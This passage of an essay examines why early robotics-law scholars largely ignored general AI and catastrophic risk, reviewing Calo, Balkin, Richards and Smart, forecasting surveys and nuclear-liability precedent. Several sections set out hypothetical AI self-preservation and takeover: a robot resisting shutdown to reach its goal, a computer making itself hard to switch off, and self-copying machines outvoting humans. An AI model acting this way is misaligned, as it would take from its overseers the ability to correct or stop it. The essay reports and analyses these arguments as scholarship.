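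Calo thought Boyle had stopped too soon, so he added several steps and called the result the "Copy or Vote Paradox". In it, the law accepts Boyle's machine as a person. The machine then reads a 1942 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising habitual criminals and described having children as "one of the basic civil rights of man". The only way the machine knows to reproduce is to copy itself, so it claims a right to do that. Because each copy is as much a person as the original, the copies expect to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually they demand the vote.

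Nothing limits the number of copies. If they doubled every day, one machine's descendants would outnumber all eligible voters in the United States in about four weeks. To prevent this, the government would have to take away either the right to copy or the right to vote, both of which it would normally regard as fundamental.

One way out is to deny that every legal person must have a vote. Corporations are legal persons, and they can set up as many subsidiaries as they like, but none of them can vote. Solum had already pointed out that different kinds of legal person have different sets of rights. This answer works if the machine is a person only for legal convenience, as a corporation arguably is, but it works less well if the machine is conscious. A corporation's shareholders can usually vote for themselves, while a conscious machine would have no other say in the laws it had to obey. Restricting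 copying may be the lesser evil, although most people would be horrified if a government restricted how many children humans could have.

### Was it cheating?

Calo used the paradox to criticise the wider literature on human-level AI. He wrote that scholars interested in the subject tend to pick out a specific question they can discuss intelligibly, which he called "cheating", and he gave Boyle as an example. He was kinder about Solum, whose approach he described as "older, wiser" in comparison with a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White that treats software as though it had intentions.

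The criticism of Boyle is partly fair. If a court ruled that nobody may shut the machine down, somebody would soon have to decide what else it was allowed to do. The criticism also fits Hubbard, who argued for self-ownership but mostly left aside the wider political rights, where the paradox arises. It fits Solum less well. He discussed two very different cases, answered a long list of objections, and said he wanted only to suggest a way of thinking about the problem. But he dealt with the most important consequence, a takeover by machines, in a single paragraph.

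A narrow question can still be worth answering. If Boyle's machine existed, a judge might well be asked to stop somebody from switching it off, and would have to rule without first redesigning Congress. The charge that it is cheating to answer one question out of many is also awkward for Calo, who answered none. He doubted that human-level AI was coming and set the subject aside after a page.

Calo also complained that discussions of robotics and law tend to "dwell exclusively on the prospect of robot agency". He wanted scholars to write less about whether machines could be agents and more about the other ways robots would change the law.

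### Advanced AI as a danger

A smaller group of legal writers treated advanced AI as a danger or a problem for government. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, used his 2004 book *Catastrophe* to discuss superintelligent machines along with asteroids, bioterrorism and accidents in particle accelerators. He proposed that governments weigh the costs and benefits of preventing even very unlikely disasters of this kind, and he wanted more lawyers to understand science.

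John McGinnis of Northwestern University argued in "Accelerating AI" (2010) that governments couldn't realistically ban advanced AI, partly because of its military value. He proposed that the US government support research on "friendly AI", meaning machines designed not to harm people.

In 2013 Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty on technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, including AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology. The treaty would have applied the precautionary principle and relied on a body of experts to assess the risks.

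These proposals seem to have had little influence on robotics law. Calo's article cites none of the three, though several of its 298 footnotes concern conscious machines and legal personhood. One article is a small sample, but this one surveyed the new field and drew on the personhood literature going back to 1981. Vladeck did cite Bostrom in a footnote.

The silence was therefore mostly about control. Legal scholars had spent decades on what people might owe a thinking machine, and much less on how to stop one. Their examples usually involve a machine that asks for its rights and waits for an answer. Solum's AI hires a lawyer, and even the machine in the Copy or Vote Paradox takes over by winning elections. Hubbard's university computer makes itself almost impossible to shut down before it asks for anything, but his article is mostly about whether the computer deserves to be free.

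## What reasons did the scholars give for leaving general AI out?

Most of the scholars gave no reason. A few only stated the scope of their work, as RoboLaw's researchers did when they limited their ethical work to short- and medium-term challenges. The main exception is Calo, who defended the omission briefly in 2015 and at more length in 2017. Richards and Smart gave a different kind of reason, that a robot is a tool however clever it looks.

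### A page in 2015

"Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" sets general AI aside in a caveat of about a page. Calo writes that little in the literature gives him confidence that AI will approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future, and that there are "analytic and technical reasons" to believe robots will never think like people. If they did, he writes, the problems would be "of entirely another order", which he illustrates with the Copy or Vote Paradox. He then turns to the "immediate commercial prospects" of robotics, because even robots that companies could already build raised hard legal questions.

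Earlier in the article, Calo contrasts his position with that of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that he was radical about what computers would be able to do and conservative about how much they would change society. Calo says his commitments are the opposite. He promises no references to HAL or C3PO and expects robots to improve mostly through lower prices and solutions to known technical problems, but he still expects deep social and legal tensions.

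Simon's example is a decent argument for caution. In his 1965 book, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they couldn't, and anyone in 2014 who knew the history of AI could list similar failed forecasts.

The caveat treats several different ideas as one. It starts with authors who imagine machines with "a human-like consciousness", then mentions human-level intelligence and thinking like people, and ends with robots that "wake up". The AI risk community was worried about ability. If a system can outplan its makers, it matters little whether it has an inner life.

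"Of entirely another order" is also a strange reason for leaving problems out, since bigger problems usually deserve more attention and Calo calls these "vastly underappreciated". The reason only works if the problems are very unlikely or very far off, so it depends almost entirely on his forecast. His point about near-term robots doesn't depend on that forecast, and the rest of his article supports it well. But it explains only Calo's choice of subject, and several dozen people were writing about robots by then.

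### Soup and the frame problem

Calo supports the forecast with a footnote citing three books from the 1980s. He draws on the first, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), to say that AI may never overcome the "frame problem". Fodor described this as the problem of how a robot's program could work out which of its beliefs to reconsider once it had started doing something.

Suppose a kitchen robot has ten thousand facts about a house in its memory, and it carries a bowl of soup from the stove to the table. A few of the facts are now out of date, including where the bowl and the soup are, but most aren't, such as the colour of the walls and the age of the cat. A person knows without thinking which ones to update, but a programmer has to tell the robot, and nobody could write down everything that carrying soup leaves unchanged. Checking all ten thousand facts after every movement would take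 too long. To check only the relevant ones, the robot would have to tell which are relevant, which is the ability it lacks. A short fixed list wouldn't work either, because the cat becomes relevant if it is asleep on the table.

Fodor thought the difficulty was deep because almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other. He expected science to make progress on narrow abilities like seeing, but was pessimistic about general thought.

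The other two books bear less directly on the forecast. John Searle's was about understanding. The man with the rule book in his Chinese Room gives perfectly good answers, so even if Searle was right that the man understands nothing, this doesn't limit what a machine can do. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules can prove, and that a mind therefore can't be a computer program. His argument does concern ability, at least in mathematics. Calo says that Fodor's work is contested and points readers to Steven Goldberg's criticism of Searle and Penrose.

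He also writes, to the three men's credit, that AI made so little progress over the next decade or so that people call the period the "AI Winter". This supports them less than it seems to, because the slump had already started when Penrose's book came out. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also mentions another explanation, that researchers had relied too heavily on programs that apply logical rules to symbols and neglected other techniques. If they had chosen the wrong method, the slump is not evidence of what machines can never do. By 2014 a different method was already doing well. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had beaten its rivals by a wide margin in the best-known contest for recognising objects in photographs.

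Systems like that one learn from examples and don't keep a list of beliefs to check one by one. Philosophers can still argue about whether this solves Fodor's problem or avoids it. In 2014 it would have been hard to know how much the method would achieve.

### What AI researchers expected

Calo could have compared his forecast with the survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. A short version of their paper came out in 2014, after Calo had presented his own paper but before he published it.

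The survey used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine at least as good as an ordinary person at most jobs, because familiar terms like "artificial intelligence" might have linked the survey with particular groups or opinions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine, assuming no major disruption to science. They also divided 100 per cent between five outcomes for humanity if one were built, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. The table gives each group's median years and average figure for catastrophe.

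| Group | Asked | Replied | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
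| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The sample has obvious problems. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, while 72 came from the meetings on general AI, whose participants were the keenest to reply. This affects the estimates of danger more than the dates. The 29 experts put the even chance at 2050, only ten years later than the whole sample, but their average for the danger is a third of the figure from the general AI meetings. Of the top 100 authors, 71 didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the question.

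Other polls gave Calo's doubts more support. Müller and Bostrom also report one from 2006, taken at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, which asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 said more than fifty years and another 50 said never. The question set a more demanding standard, but the answers show that Calo's doubts were respectable.

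Still, the most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 gave a one in ten chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024. A lawyer would be giving poor advice by telling a client to ignore a one in ten chance of something enormous within about a decade. The phrase "the foreseeable future" is vague enough to fit a median estimate of 2050, but it obscures the smaller chance that such machines would arrive sooner.

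Another survey result may help explain why people who studied robots saw no sign of general AI. Only 4 per cent of respondents picked robotics when asked which lines of research might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. More than a third picked "embodied systems", so respondents hadn't ruled out a role for physical bodies. But about 40 per cent picked neural networks, and nearly as many picked faster hardware and large datasets, none of which would have stood out in a paper about delivery drones.

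### The Android Fallacy

Richards and Smart left general AI out because they worried that a bad metaphor can mislead courts for decades, as they explained in their essay for the first We Robot conference. Their example was a 1928 case in which the US Supreme Court compared a search to entering a house, and held that police who tapped a phone line from outside hadn't searched anything. The court didn't overrule that decision until 1967. Richards and Smart thought the worst metaphor for a robot was a person, and called that comparison the "Android Fallacy".

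The fallacy is to think that robots are like us, only synthetic, and that a robot shaped like a human differs in some important way from one that isn't. Engineers encourage this when they call cameras "eyes" or describe a robot as "scared" of an obstacle. In a passage in Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, Richards and Smart answer that robots are tools and will remain so "for many years". A robot is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but it never receives exactly the same inputs twice. A half-degree change in temperature or a small change in the light can alter what it does, so people see it behave differently in what looks like the same situation and mistake this for free will.

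The legal point is a good one, because if a court thinks a delivery robot chose to run someone over, the company that designed it looks less responsible. The reviewer for Jotwell mentioned this danger too, but he took the essay's main lesson to be that lawyers should beware of metaphors in general. He also noted that the essay hardly discussed any legal problems. In *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, Smart and Richards (2015) also took the argument to engineers, telling them that lawyers would write the laws, so the words roboticists used in front of lawmakers would matter.

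The AI risk community's argument could apply to a tool, because it doesn't require free will, feelings or a human shape. A chess program can be deterministic in this sense, playing the same move every time from the same position, yet its programmers can't predict its moves and will lose to it. The AI risk community feared a system like that which could act far beyond a chessboard, in pursuit of a goal its makers had specified badly. Bostrom also warned readers against imagining machines as people, so he and the two robot scholars agreed on that point.

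The word "tool" also suggests something that does nothing unless a person is using it. According to Open Rights Group, Smart told the conference that even sophisticated, autonomous robots are "always going to be toasters", a stronger claim than the essay's "for many years". Asked how a robot differs from an AI without a body, he said that his iPad couldn't stab him in bed. His answer shows that he was thinking of harm as a physical attack by one machine on one person.

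A month later, in May 2012, the AI risk community had a separate argument about tools. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that engineers could build a general AI to work like a route planner. It would calculate and display the best plan, and a person would decide whether to act on it. Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that such a program still has to search for plans. A powerful enough search might find one that meets the user's stated criteria in a disastrous way, and the user might not notice. He also thought the search itself could come to include steps like obtaining more computing power.

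Neither Karnofsky nor Richards and Smart settled the matter, but Karnofsky's idea of a tool is more useful. His AI is a tool because engineers have built it to stop and wait for a person. Richards and Smart treated every robot as a tool, including ones that act by themselves, even though they defined a robot as an "autonomous agent" with mental agency. The Android Fallacy is therefore a sound reason not to give robots rights or blame them for accidents, but it gives no reason to think that people will be able to control them.

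Others have objected to the tool view. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, a reply to the British principles of robotics, pointed out that AI has "no obvious ceiling at below-human level", so a claim about what robots are today may not stay true. Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, preferred a continuum between tools and people, with rights and responsibilities that depend on where a system falls. Weng and Pagallo (2024), in *I, Robot?*, still use the fallacy's name in the debate about legal personality for robots.

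### Calo's essay of 2017

By 2017 Bostrom's book was famous, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had repeated its warnings. Calo discussed them briefly in his essay on AI policy, under the heading "On the AI Apocalypse". He called the fear "oddly tenacious", but conceded that if it were justified, worrying about anything else in AI policy would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Calo wrote this two or three years after the period of silence, so it's better evidence of how he defended the omission than of what caused it.

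He begins with the technical objection that no existing research showed how to build a machine with the full intelligence of even a lower mammal, let alone a human. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had already answered this kind of objection in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short essay from 2014, with a story from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can miss a path that someone is about to find, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and many things that experts call impossible do stay impossible. Bostrom wrote that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close, because the problem of control might take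 a long time to solve.

Calo also says "the mainstream AI community" believes that machines able to form an intent to harm people are hundreds of years away. The surveys don't really support this. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's sample had given 2050 as the date for machines that could do most jobs. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. The 80 who replied were sceptical overall. A quarter chose "never" and about two thirds chose "more than 25 years", an option that covers 26 years as well as hundreds.

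He adds that almost all the warnings come from people who have never worked in AI. In a footnote just below, he credits Russell with comparing the danger to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

His next argument, which he takes from other critics, is that even a superintelligence would have no reason to want to rule the world unless someone programmed it to. As Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, put it, computers don't have testosterone. Bostrom had answered this in 2012 by arguing that, whatever a system's goal is, it will usually be more likely to reach it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gets more resources. Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. This argument doesn't assume any desire for power, so LeCun's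 joke doesn't answer it. The argument is strongest for a machine that pursues one result by any available means, and much weaker for one that answers a question and stops.

Calo seems to have seen this, because he separates a machine that kills on purpose from one that kills by accident while pursuing some arbitrary goal. His example of the accident is Bostrom's AI that destroys the Earth to make paperclips. He admits that the idea "has its attractions", since computers do what people tell them to do, not what people want. But he finds it unlikely that a machine would be so primitive that it sees only one goal and also so advanced that it can outwit all of humanity.

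This is his most interesting objection, and Bostrom replies that the two qualities are independent. By intelligence he means skill at reaching goals, and in principle almost any level of it can go with almost any goal. A very clever machine might understand that nobody wanted this many paperclips and still have no reason to stop making them. Russell explains in his essay how the goal could come out wrong without anyone being stupid. When a system optimises for some things and its instructions leave out others, it will often push the omitted ones to extremes, and a more capable system can affect more of them. If a company tells a program to run a warehouse as cheaply as possible and forgets to mention the staff's comfort, the program turns off the heating in January.

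Calo's objection still has some force. Even if a single-minded machine is possible in principle, the systems that companies actually build might not be like that. A program that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing may also pick up a good deal of what people want. But his argument only counts against a machine with one crude goal. A machine with a long and sensible list of goals could cause the same trouble if the list left out something important, and it wouldn't seem primitive.

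He finds it "perhaps more worrying" that a person or group could use AI to attack society, for example by compromising nuclear security or crashing markets. But he thinks such an attack is unlikely to end humanity.

Calo also jokes in the footnotes about Bostrom's 2003 paper on the possibility that we live in a computer simulation run by our descendants. Calo reasons that if AI kills everyone, there will be no descendants to run it, so Bostrom must be wrong about something. But the two claims are compatible, because Bostrom argued only that at least one of three things is true, and one of them is that civilisations like ours nearly always die out before they can run such simulations.

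The argument Calo considers strongest is that worrying about a remote threat drew attention away from harm AI was already causing, for instance when courts used secret algorithms to sentence defendants. He and the researcher Kate Crawford had made the same complaint in 2016. Russell has since answered that if astronomers saw a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would call it too soon to start work. The comparison assumes that the threat is real, which is the point in dispute. Bostrom's older complaint is harder to answer. He wrote in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly than on threats to human survival, so research on those threats can't have taken many people away from other problems.

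The argument that general AI is a distraction may have had merit in 2017, but it poorly explains why scholars left the subject out before 2015. Hardly anyone at We Robot had been writing about general AI, so there was no distraction yet. Calo also accepts that even a remote chance of catastrophe would justify some attention.

### AI at the end of 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure for the best public models was about an hour, mostly on software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In METR's original results, task length had doubled every four months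 (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In its update, METR added tasks that it expected to take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

During a long programming task, a model has to repeatedly identify which of its earlier assumptions a new change has made false, or its program stops working. Fodor asked how a machine could ever do something close to this. METR's measure only requires models to succeed half the time, so they may not do this reliably, but the frame problem hasn't stopped them from doing it.

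AI models are weaker at tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. High-level machine intelligence as Müller and Bostrom define it hasn't arrived, because their definition covers most human professions, many of which involve working with one's hands. But it is much harder now to say that there is no path to it.

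Calo's doubts about when general AI would arrive were fairly ordinary in 2015 and for several years afterwards. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which AI researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, using a stricter definition that covered nearly every task a person can do. Calo's suggestion that it might never arrive was less common, at least among the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed. When asked for the year by which the chance would be even, 7 of the 170 answered "never".

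## Which habits of legal scholarship help explain the silence?

Few robotics lawyers said why they left general AI out, and they may not all have shared Calo's doubts about when it would arrive. Their working habits may explain more. They defined robots by physical action, reasoned from existing law, and had often started out in Internet law. They wrote while legislatures were busy with cars and drones, and some may have worried about sounding like science fiction. Hardly anyone named these habits as causes, so the case for each is an inference. One way to test it is to check whether the same habit would also have kept out subjects that the scholars did write about.

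### Machines without bodies

If a robot by definition has to act on the world, a program that only thinks belongs to some other field. But the scholars didn't apply the definition strictly, and they also discussed programs that have no body. Calo asked who would be guilty if a program that shops at random on Amazon bought Nazi memorabilia in France. He also mentioned a book that Amazon listed for $23.6 million after pricing programs reacted to one another. University of Miami's *We Robot 2014* (2014) included robotic surveillance of email among the conference's topics.

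Jack Balkin, who had been the discussant for the robot judge, replied to Calo in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that he didn't distinguish sharply between robots and AI agents and expected the difference to blur. A smart home that controls the heating, orders the groceries and briefs its owner on the day has physical, economic and social effects. Balkin also denied that the power to injure people was an essential quality of robots. He argued that it stood out to lawyers because judges had earlier limited claims for purely economic loss from digital technology. If judges had been more generous to people who lost data, a robot that broke someone's arm would have looked less like a new legal problem. He added that a collapse of the securities markets could be catastrophic without physically hurting anyone.

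General AI doesn't appear in Balkin's essay, which suggests that the definition wasn't what kept it out. Balkin agreed with Calo that the law was a long way from treating machines as self-conscious holders of rights. He thought the main question, at least for the time being, was how to divide rights and duties among people.

Balkin's other main idea, the "substitution effect", suggests a better explanation. People put robots and AI agents in the place of humans or animals, but only for certain purposes. A government might send robots to war because they have no families and don't come home in body bags, but it would not give them a soldier's pension. Balkin called such machines "special-purpose human beings", and thought they could outperform people because they replaced only part of a person. A robot carer, for example, never gets tired.

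A general AI could replace a person at most kinds of intellectual work. Balkin dropped the distinction between robots and software but still imagined each machine doing a limited job. Imagining machines this way probably did more than the definition of a robot to keep general AI out of the scholarship, since Calo's delivery robots and Vladeck's cars also have one job each.

The line between robots and software is now harder to draw. Anthropic found in 2026 that general-purpose language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller engineers have already trained. Newer models were much better at turning what they sensed into suitable actions. On a strict reading of Calo's definition, the same model would be part of a robot while connected to the controller and outside the field while answering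 questions.

### No cases to work from

Lawyers learn to reason from cases and statutes, and by 2014 there were many of both about robots but none about general AI. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* describes a later paper in which Calo analysed hundreds of American cases from about sixty years. Calo's *Section 230 Immunity for Personal Robotics* (2009) mentions a woman who settled with her employer in 1999 after a mail-delivery robot allegedly pinned her against a wall and fractured her toe.

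But a lack of cases didn't usually stop legal scholars from writing about a question. *Open Robotics* (Calo, 2011) is about who is liable when a robot with no fixed purpose hurts somebody, and it notes that no court had yet decided this. Scholars had also been discussing machine personhood for decades, although no machine had ever sued for its freedom.

These subjects did have an existing rule that a new machine might not fit. Calo's best example comes from the maritime lawyer Craig Allen, who asked whether an unmanned submarine counts as a "vessel". International law gives vessels certain rights of passage on the understanding that their home country controls the ship and its crew. An autonomous submarine has no crew, and Calo pointed out that China has a strategic reason to argue that American ones don't qualify. Lawyers could see the problem without a court case because the rule already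 existed. Personhood is similar, because the law gives some rights to corporations and a lawyer can ask why it shouldn't give some to an AI.

Balkin wrote that lawyers see technology "through the lens of existing legal doctrines and present policy concerns". He thought this habit explained their interest in emergence. If the law had an easy answer to injuries that nobody predicted, lawyers wouldn't find unpredictable machines especially interesting, even if philosophers did.

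A machine that people can't stop doesn't upset any particular rule in this way. Tort law determines who should pay after a harm, which matters little if the harm is large enough and not at all if no courts are left. A scholar looking for a doctrine under strain would find little to work on. This would also explain why the lawyers who did write about human-level AI usually wrote about its rights. Even Calo's Copy or Vote Paradox is a conflict between two constitutional rights, although it ends with the machines in the majority. No scholar gave this reason, but it fits more of what they wrote than the absence of cases does.

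Environmental and financial law already had rules for uncertain harm, which try to keep a risk tolerable without waiting to find out whom to blame. Calo recommended them as a model for robots, and Wilson had used the precautionary principle in his proposed treaty on catastrophic technologies. Suitable doctrines therefore existed, but mostly outside Internet and injury law, the specialties of many regulars at the We Robot conference.

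### What the Internet taught

Many of these scholars had watched the Internet flourish under light regulation. *Robotics & The Law* (Calo, 2009) proposed taking "a page from the thin book of Internet law". Calo had in mind Section 230, the 1996 statute that gives websites immunity, and thought it no coincidence that Google, Facebook, MySpace and LinkedIn were all American. He later wrote that Congress and the courts had limited liability for most kinds of user conduct by 1998, early in the Internet's commercial history. In 2014 he was still asking for immunity for makers of open robots, and cited general aviation as another precedent.

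Belief in restraint may explain why some of these scholars wanted few new rules, but it doesn't explain why they wrote so little about general AI. Someone who thinks the government should leave a technology alone can say so at length, as Thierer did about robots.

The conference's founders had also drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the Internet. According to Stanford CIS's *Robot Law, book review*, Calo and Froomkin sensed in 2012 that robots were at about the stage the Internet had reached in 1988, and wanted to work out good policy in advance. At the 2015 conference, David Post, another scholar of Internet law, asked what people should have said about the Internet's development in 1983. Froomkin answered, as Grossman (2015) reports in *Multiplicity*, that if "just one lawyer" had been present when engineers created the domain name system, that lawyer would have spotted problems that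 people have struggled with ever since. He added that changes are easier at the beginning because less equipment is in use and less money is at stake.

Kristen Thomasen used cars as an example. Most still have a frame that goes back to a French designer who liked how it looked. She said that a designer thinking about safety would have put the brakes where drivers could work them with their arms, which are faster than their feet, but that nobody could change this now.

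We Robot's founders believed that lawyers should get involved early, while designs could still change. By that reasoning, general AI was an excellent subject in 2014, since nobody had built one and nearly every design decision was still open. But lawyers can join engineers' discussions only if those discussions are already happening. The first call for papers, from the University of Miami School of Law, asked for "reports from the front lines of robot design and development". In University of Miami's *We Robot 2012 Conference arrives at Miami Law* (2012), Froomkin says the real challenge is to start a conversation "between people who make the robots and those who make the rules". Robot makers could come to Miami and demonstrate a prototype, while the researchers who hoped to build general AI had no prototype to show and no customers to describe. The founders' belief in early involvement may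 therefore have led them to machines that were new but already working. This is an inference, though the wording of the call supports it.

Balkin took a third lesson from the Internet, that early guesses about a technology are often wrong. Thirty years earlier, he wrote, people might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was that it could make calls away from home. The Internet of 1991 was used mostly for email and exchanging files, and hardly resembled the Internet of 2015. A scholar who took this lesson seriously could reasonably decline to write about machines that didn't exist. But the same history is a reason to doubt that machines will stay limited to the jobs they do now.

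### Who was asking

Scholars who hope to influence the law have good reason to write about what lawmakers are deciding, and lawmakers wanted help with cars and drones. By 2015, according to Calo, dozens of states had laws specifically about robots. He also reported that several law firms, including the largest labour law firm in the world, had set up practice groups for robotics and AI. The call for the 2013 conference, posted in Legal Scholarship Blog's *Robotics and the Law* (2012), invited papers on approval by the Food and Drug Administration or the FAA, but no agency had the job of approving general AI.

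The press covered the same machines. Robohub's *We Robot live coverage on robotics and the law* (2013) called discussion of drones, driverless cars and military robots "omnipresent in mainstream media". The conference programmes followed events, and drones got their own panel in 2014, once Congress and the states had begun to legislate about them.

The evidence on funding is thin, but it suggests that officials did not set the agenda directly. Two universities hosted the first three conferences. The 2012 We Robot programme sets aside five minutes for the sponsor, Laurie Silvers, who was a graduate of the Miami law school, a trustee of the university and president of Hollywood Media Corp. Froomkin's professorship is named after her. She had no obvious reason to favour papers on drones over papers on superintelligence.

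The few records that name people's employers show more people from companies than from government agencies. University of Miami School of Law's *William Smart* (2013) lists Leila Takayama of Google[x], the Google laboratory that was developing driverless cars, as a member of the programme committee. The We Robot programme for 2014 lists a Microsoft employee as the discussant for the opening paper. People from these companies could tell the lawyers which products were coming, which probably made the discussion more practical, but there is no sign that they kept any subject out.

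Lawmakers' interests explain why the scholars wrote so much about cars and drones, but not why general AI was missing from the rest of the programme, where authors chose their own topics. Some wrote about whether the Chief Justice was a robot, or whether a robot vacuum cleaner would create more housework, though no legislator had raised either question. A conference that accepted those papers could also have accepted one on superintelligence.

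### Science fiction without the uprising

Robotics lawyers had some reason to worry that people would laugh at them. Despite its headline, Voice Media Group's *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* raises an ordinary question about liability. It opens with a police robot that mistakes a teenager for a fugitive and shoots to kill, then asks who is responsible. The following year, Funcheap's *2nd Annual Robot Conference* invited readers to the Stanford meeting to learn "if we'll be ruled by robots". A professor who wanted a state senator to take drone law seriously might well have avoided anything that encouraged such publicity. Calo's promise to leave out HAL and C3PO fits this explanation.

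Among themselves, though, the scholars did draw on science fiction. The conference's name, We Robot, plays on Asimov's *I, Robot*. Darling (2013), in *We Robot Conference 5*, introduced a session called "Bender's Law", presumably after the rude robot in the cartoon *Futurama*. One of the show's producers was a guest at that meeting. Tony Dyson, who designed R2-D2, attended in 2015. He told Grossman that hundreds of people had emailed him to say they worked in robotics because of R2-D2.

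If embarrassment played a part, it was probably about one story, in which the machines take over. That story is as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, where the robots exterminate nearly everyone. The nearest thing to it in Grossman's report of the 2015 conference is a remark by the roboticist Ken Goldberg about the Singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves until people can no longer keep up. Goldberg preferred what he called "the Multiplicity", in which many different machines work with many people. The lawyers had invited roboticists to learn what was realistic, and Goldberg said that fast growth in computing power had created unrealistic expectations and that reality was "lagging quite far behind science fiction".

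Critics have since complained that robotics lawyers stayed too close to science fiction, borrowing its picture of robots as separate bodies, clearly distinct from people, and its worry about what will become of humanity. The boundaries of real systems are less clear. A robot vacuum cleaner may depend on servers in another country, and a delivery rider who follows an app's instructions all day is working as part of a machine. Some films have machines without bodies, such as HAL, but the heroes usually win by destroying some physical core. Most of the legal writing these critics discuss appeared after 2015, so it is only indirect evidence about the earlier silence.

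Balkin posted a draft of his essay in March 2015. In the published version, he also warned that stories about artificial beings are so vivid that lawyers may feel surer than they should about what robots will do. People have told such stories since the Greek craftsman Daedalus, whose statues were supposedly so lifelike that they would run away unless chained.

The field could have both stayed too close to science fiction, as the complaint goes, and been embarrassed by it. The early scholars seem to have kept the films' idea of a robot as a separate body that might hurt somebody, but dropped the plot in which people lose control of it. The AI risk community did roughly the reverse, worrying about people losing control of a system that might have no body.

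### How lawyers came to write about reactor accidents

Lawyers have studied remote and enormous harms before. In 1954 Congress allowed American companies to own nuclear reactors, and the companies wanted to know who would pay if one failed. Insurers pooled their resources but could offer only $60 million of cover. The industry's trade association asked lawyers at Columbia University to study the problem. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a worst-case estimate of 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

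In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for a single accident at $560 million and had the government cover all but the first $60 million. The country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up three months later. In 1959 three law professors at the University of Michigan published *Atoms and the Law*, a book of about 1,500 pages.

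All of this happened before any accident at a commercial power station, so there were no cases about one. The experts the Commission consulted also thought a major release of radiation very unlikely, with guesses ranging from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per year for each large reactor. The most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought a catastrophe much more likely than that if anyone built high-level machine intelligence. The two estimates measure different things, but the comparison suggests that a low probability alone doesn't keep lawyers away from a subject.

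The lawyers had an industry that would not build until the question of liability was settled, and a government body that had estimated the danger. Climate law also developed around official action, after governments set up a scientific panel in 1988 and agreed on a treaty in 1992. In 2014, no AI company was telling Congress that it would stop work unless its liability was limited, and no agency had published a worst-case estimate for general AI.

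Reactors differed from general AI in other ways too. After Hiroshima nobody doubted that splitting atoms could kill people on a large scale, whereas many computer scientists doubted that superintelligence was possible. Even in the Commission's worst case, the country would still have courts and insurers, so it made sense to ask who should pay. The nuclear example therefore supports two of the explanations, that lawyers respond to what governments and companies are asking and that they look for an existing rule that has become hard to apply, but it can't show which mattered more.

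Individual scholars, including Posner, McGinnis and Wilson, wrote about dangerous AI without being asked. At least one founder of the We Robot conference, Calo, knew some of this work. In a footnote to *Open Robotics* in 2011, a year before the first conference, he recommended McGinnis's article as a short but interesting discussion of the threats that AI might pose to humans. In the same footnote, he left robot rights and the responsibility of autonomous machines to other writers.

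## How did the AI risk community regard law, and when did the two groups meet?

The AI risk community wrote about as little on law as robotics lawyers wrote on general AI, though for a different reason. Its members believed nobody yet knew how to build a very capable machine that would do what people wanted, and a law can't make developers do what nobody knows how to do.

### "Name one specific regulation"

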